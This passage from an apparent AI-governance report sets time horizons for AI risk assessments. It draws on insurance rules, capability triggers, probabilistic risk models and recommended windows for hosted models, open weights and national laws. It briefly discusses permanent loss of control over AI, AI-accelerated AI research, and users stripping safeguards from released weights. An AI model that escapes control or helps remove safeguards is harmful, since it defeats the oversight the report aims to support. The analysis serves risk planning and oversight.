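Insurance seems to offer the best precedent for a short window. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 outcomes over the next year. One year is reasonable because insurers can raise prices, drop risky business or find new capital fairly quickly, so the review interval and lead time are both short.

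The insurance test also accounts for costs beyond one year. At the end of the year, the insurer must still have enough assets to cover the estimated cost of its remaining claims, some of which won't fall due for decades. An AI developer could copy this by adding to each one-year assessment an estimate of the harm that models already released could still do. Otherwise, a one-year limit would leave out most of the harm from a model nobody can recall. The insurance limit is also lenient for catastrophes, because customers of a failed insurer can find another, but people couldn't recover from a permanent loss of control over AI.

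### Capability triggers

Many AI companies tie their safety measures to what a model can do rather than to a date. When a model passes a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards or improve its security. Governments have used computing power as a rough substitute for capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

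The argument for triggers is that they don't require anyone to predict when a capability will arrive. The experts described in Section 8 misjudged AI over eight months. With a trigger, action comes sooner if progress speeds up and later if it slows, whereas a calendar review happens on a fixed date.

Triggers also have a serious weakness as measures of risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold mainly shows that harm is possible, and often leaves out factors such as who might attack and how well people can defend themselves. More users or weaker safeguards can raise the hazard rate even if a model's capabilities stay the same. Companies also define their triggers differently. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add, so the same model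 could cross one and not the other.

A company may also notice too late that it has passed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities advance in one year as far as they would have in two, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account of this threshold changed in its filings to investors. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, and was still "evaluating the implications".

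METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. If it had, Anthropic recognised the crossing 118 days late. With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's measure of task length would nearly double over that delay.

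A trigger based on the overall pace of progress will trip late. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with a simple model in which capabilities depend on both algorithms and computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both research labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three. AI will therefore have already transformed researchers' work by the time the overall pace has doubled.

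A trigger based on researchers' productivity would trip sooner, but productivity is hard to measure. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

Companies can also act on what they expect, as Anthropic did in November. This gives them more time, but outsiders then have to trust the company's forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster.

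### Combining triggers with the calendar

A trigger is useful only if it trips early enough for the remedy to be working before a model becomes dangerous. If a capability doubles every g days, and the company needs w days to notice the trigger and put the remedy in place, the trigger should be at

C_trigger = C_danger / 2^(w/g)

Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could complete 100-hour tasks, a figure invented for this example. Suppose also that detection takes 118 days, as it may have at Anthropic, and the remedy takes 229 days, as the jailbreak-finding method did. If the task length models can complete doubles every 131 days, the company should set its trigger at about 16 hours. The trigger should be 29 hours if the doubling time is 197 days, METR's figure for the whole record, and 7.5 hours if it is 93 days. A company therefore needs a forecast of growth to set a trigger properly,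 even though the main attraction of triggers is avoiding forecasts.

The same formula shows why triggers don't work for slow remedies. If the remedy takes five years and capability doubles every 131 days, the trigger has to be set at tasks about 12 seconds long, a level that AI models passed years ago. A government that waits for a sign of danger before starting such a remedy will almost certainly finish too late, so it has to decide from a long-range assessment, however uncertain.

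The two approaches therefore work best together. A company can review its risks at least every six months, and sooner if a trigger trips. The triggers catch sudden advances between scheduled reviews, and the reviews cover dangers that the triggers miss, such as a jump in use. The company still has to calculate its window using the full six months, because the triggers might not trip.

### Estimating the chance for each year

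To calculate the risk over a window, an assessor needs a probability for each year in it. The usual method for disasters with no historical record is probabilistic risk assessment, which American nuclear engineers first applied on a large scale in a 1975 study of reactor safety. Analysts break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. They can work backwards from the disaster to the failures that could cause it, using a fault tree, or forwards from a first failure through the safeguards that might stop it, using an event tree.

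According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, such models could usefully estimate the probability that an AI system will exceed a particular threshold of harm within a defined time horizon. The method is harder to apply to AI than to reactors because it assumes that analysts can list the possible failures in advance. Most current AI risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related.

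*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) asks assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence and make the effect of a longer window easy to see. Extending the window from one year to ten raises a rare, constant risk by one order of magnitude, but it raises risk B by three, from 0.01% to 9.9%.

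Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to build a fuller model. The first starts from detailed attack scenarios, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does (see section 1), and typically produces an expected loss per year. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which new evidence about one part changes the probabilities of connected parts. Bayesian networks suit frequent reviews because assessors can add evidence as it arrives.

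A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, which is a problem if AI speeds up AI research. One solution is to build a copy of the network for each year and use one year's capability as an input to the next. This gives the assessor a separate probability for each year, which the formula in section 5 requires, and makes the growth assumption explicit.

### What to report

An assessment should give the total probability of harm over several windows, because its readers face different decisions. It should also state how fast the hazard is assumed to grow and include a slower and a faster variant. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace (see section 6). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times, which suggests how far apart the variants might be.

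If the hazard grows in step with capability, and the central estimate corresponds to risk B's yearly doubling, then the hazard grows by 57% a year at the low end of METR's range and by 183% at the high end.

| Growth of the hazard | Chance within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 8 years | Worst single year of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, 57% a year | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Central, 100% a year | 0.03% | 0.31% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
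| Faster, 183% a year | 0.04% | 0.98% | 21% | 14% |

The growth assumption hardly matters over two years, but over eight it changes the result more than thirtyfold. In the faster variant, the yearly chance would exceed 100% in year ten, so an assessor with a ten-year window would also have to say when the growth stops. These variants cover only uncertainty about capability, and uncertainty about use, misbehaviour and safeguards could widen the range further.

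The last column is useful because a total doesn't show whether the final year is very dangerous. An official who would accept a 21% chance spread evenly over eight years, about 3% a year, might not accept a 14% chance in a single one of those years. Rootzén and Katz recommend plotting the chance for every year, which takes little extra work once the assessor has calculated the total.

Assessors should also report how severe the harm could be beyond the threshold that defines it. Suppose two AI risks each have a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the chance of more than $10 billion is 1% × 10^(−1/ξ), where ξ is the shape parameter from section 4 and a higher ξ means a heavier tail. That chance is 0.01% if the first risk has ξ = 0.5, and about 0.2% if the second has ξ = 1.5. Reporting only the chance of exceeding $1 billion would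 make the two risks look the same. Adding the chances of exceeding ten and a hundred times the threshold would show the difference, even if the assessor has to give a range for each.

For failures that happen in use, the assessor should report the failure rate per use and the expected number of uses separately. Readers can then update the expected number of failures if use grows faster than planned. The assessor should also say which kinds of use the tests covered, because the rate may not hold for other kinds.

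When nobody can agree on a growth rate, a wide range may not settle a decision. Rootzén and Katz suggest designing for a smaller risk than usual and making the structure easy to strengthen later. They admit they have no rule for how much smaller the risk should be. For AI, the equivalent might be a law that lets a regulator tighten its limits without new legislation.

### Horizons for three AI decisions

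The table applies the rule to three decisions. The horizons are this report's recommendations; no regulator or standard sets them. An assessor with better figures for the lead times should change the horizons.

| Decision | Recommended horizon | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a hosted model that the developer can withdraw | 18 months | Up to ten months to notice a change, then eight to build a new safeguard |
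| Releasing weights that nobody can recall | 10 years, plus an estimate of the harm remaining afterwards | The decision has no end date, and defences outside the company may take years to build |
| Starting a national programme or passing a law | 20 years | About five years before it works fully, then fifteen in service |

For the hosted model, the ten months are the sum of a six-month review interval and a four-month delay in detection. If the developer would reliably withdraw the model at the first sign of danger, an eleven-month horizon would be enough, because cutting off access takes only days. But a company with paying customers may prefer to keep the model running while it builds a better safeguard. The developer will probably also replace the model within 18 months, so the assessment should include the successors the developer expects to host.

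A hosted model could also become impossible to recall if someone stole its weights. The developer should therefore estimate the chance of theft within the 18 months and count the resulting harm over ten years.

Decisions to release a model's weights need a longer time horizon because later reviews can't reverse them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies a model's expected yearly harm by a factor for how people can access it. Public access through the developer's own servers has a factor of 1, restricted access has a lower one, and open weights can have a higher one because users can remove the safeguards. Suppose the factor for open weights is 3. Over one year, releasing the weights would cause three times as much expected harm as hosting the model. If the hosted model runs for 18 months and the released one stays in use for ten years, releasing the weights would cause 20 times as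 much. This assumes that yearly harm stays constant, although better defences could reduce it and new tools could increase it.

Developers should report the total harm they expect from a model as well as the amount that their release adds. A developer might object that somebody else will release an equally capable model within months, so its own release matters only until then. This may be true of any single release, but every developer can make the same argument. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against a baseline that keeps shifting, the total can rise without anyone noticing.

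The figures for the national programme are the least certain. Five years is a guess based on how long the AI Act took, and a programme that trains inspectors or rebuilds infrastructure could take longer. Assessing a programme meant to last twenty years over a shorter window would leave out the benefits of its final years. Officials who are reluctant to rely on a twenty-year forecast of AI can use scenarios for the later years and plan to revise the programme as evidence arrives.

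The pace of AI progress affects the horizons because it changes how often assessors need to review a risk and how long a decision matters.

| Decision | If capabilities grow more slowly | If capabilities grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2 years, with yearly reviews | 15 months, with reviews every three months |
| Released weights | 15 years | 10 years, with the first three reported separately |
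| National programme or law | 30 years | 20 years, with a separate assessment of stopgap measures |

Faster growth shortens the hosted model's window only because the developer reviews the model more often. A company that can't manage quarterly reviews should keep to 18 months. Even in the shorter window of 15 months, METR's measure of task length would grow about elevenfold at its pace of doubling every 131 days.

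If open models improve slowly, the window for assessing released weights should be longer, because an old model would stay useful to attackers until a better one came out. With faster improvement, newer models would overtake it sooner, and most of the harm it adds would probably come in the first few years. Faster improvement doesn't justify a shorter window, though, because copies of the old model would still exist and people could combine them with better tools.

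For a national programme, slower growth means the finished system would stay useful for longer. With faster growth, much of the danger could arrive in the five years before the programme works, so officials would also need measures they can introduce quickly, such as reporting requirements or limits on access to the most dangerous models. If a measure takes one year to introduce and officials review it every year, the rule gives it a minimum window of two years.
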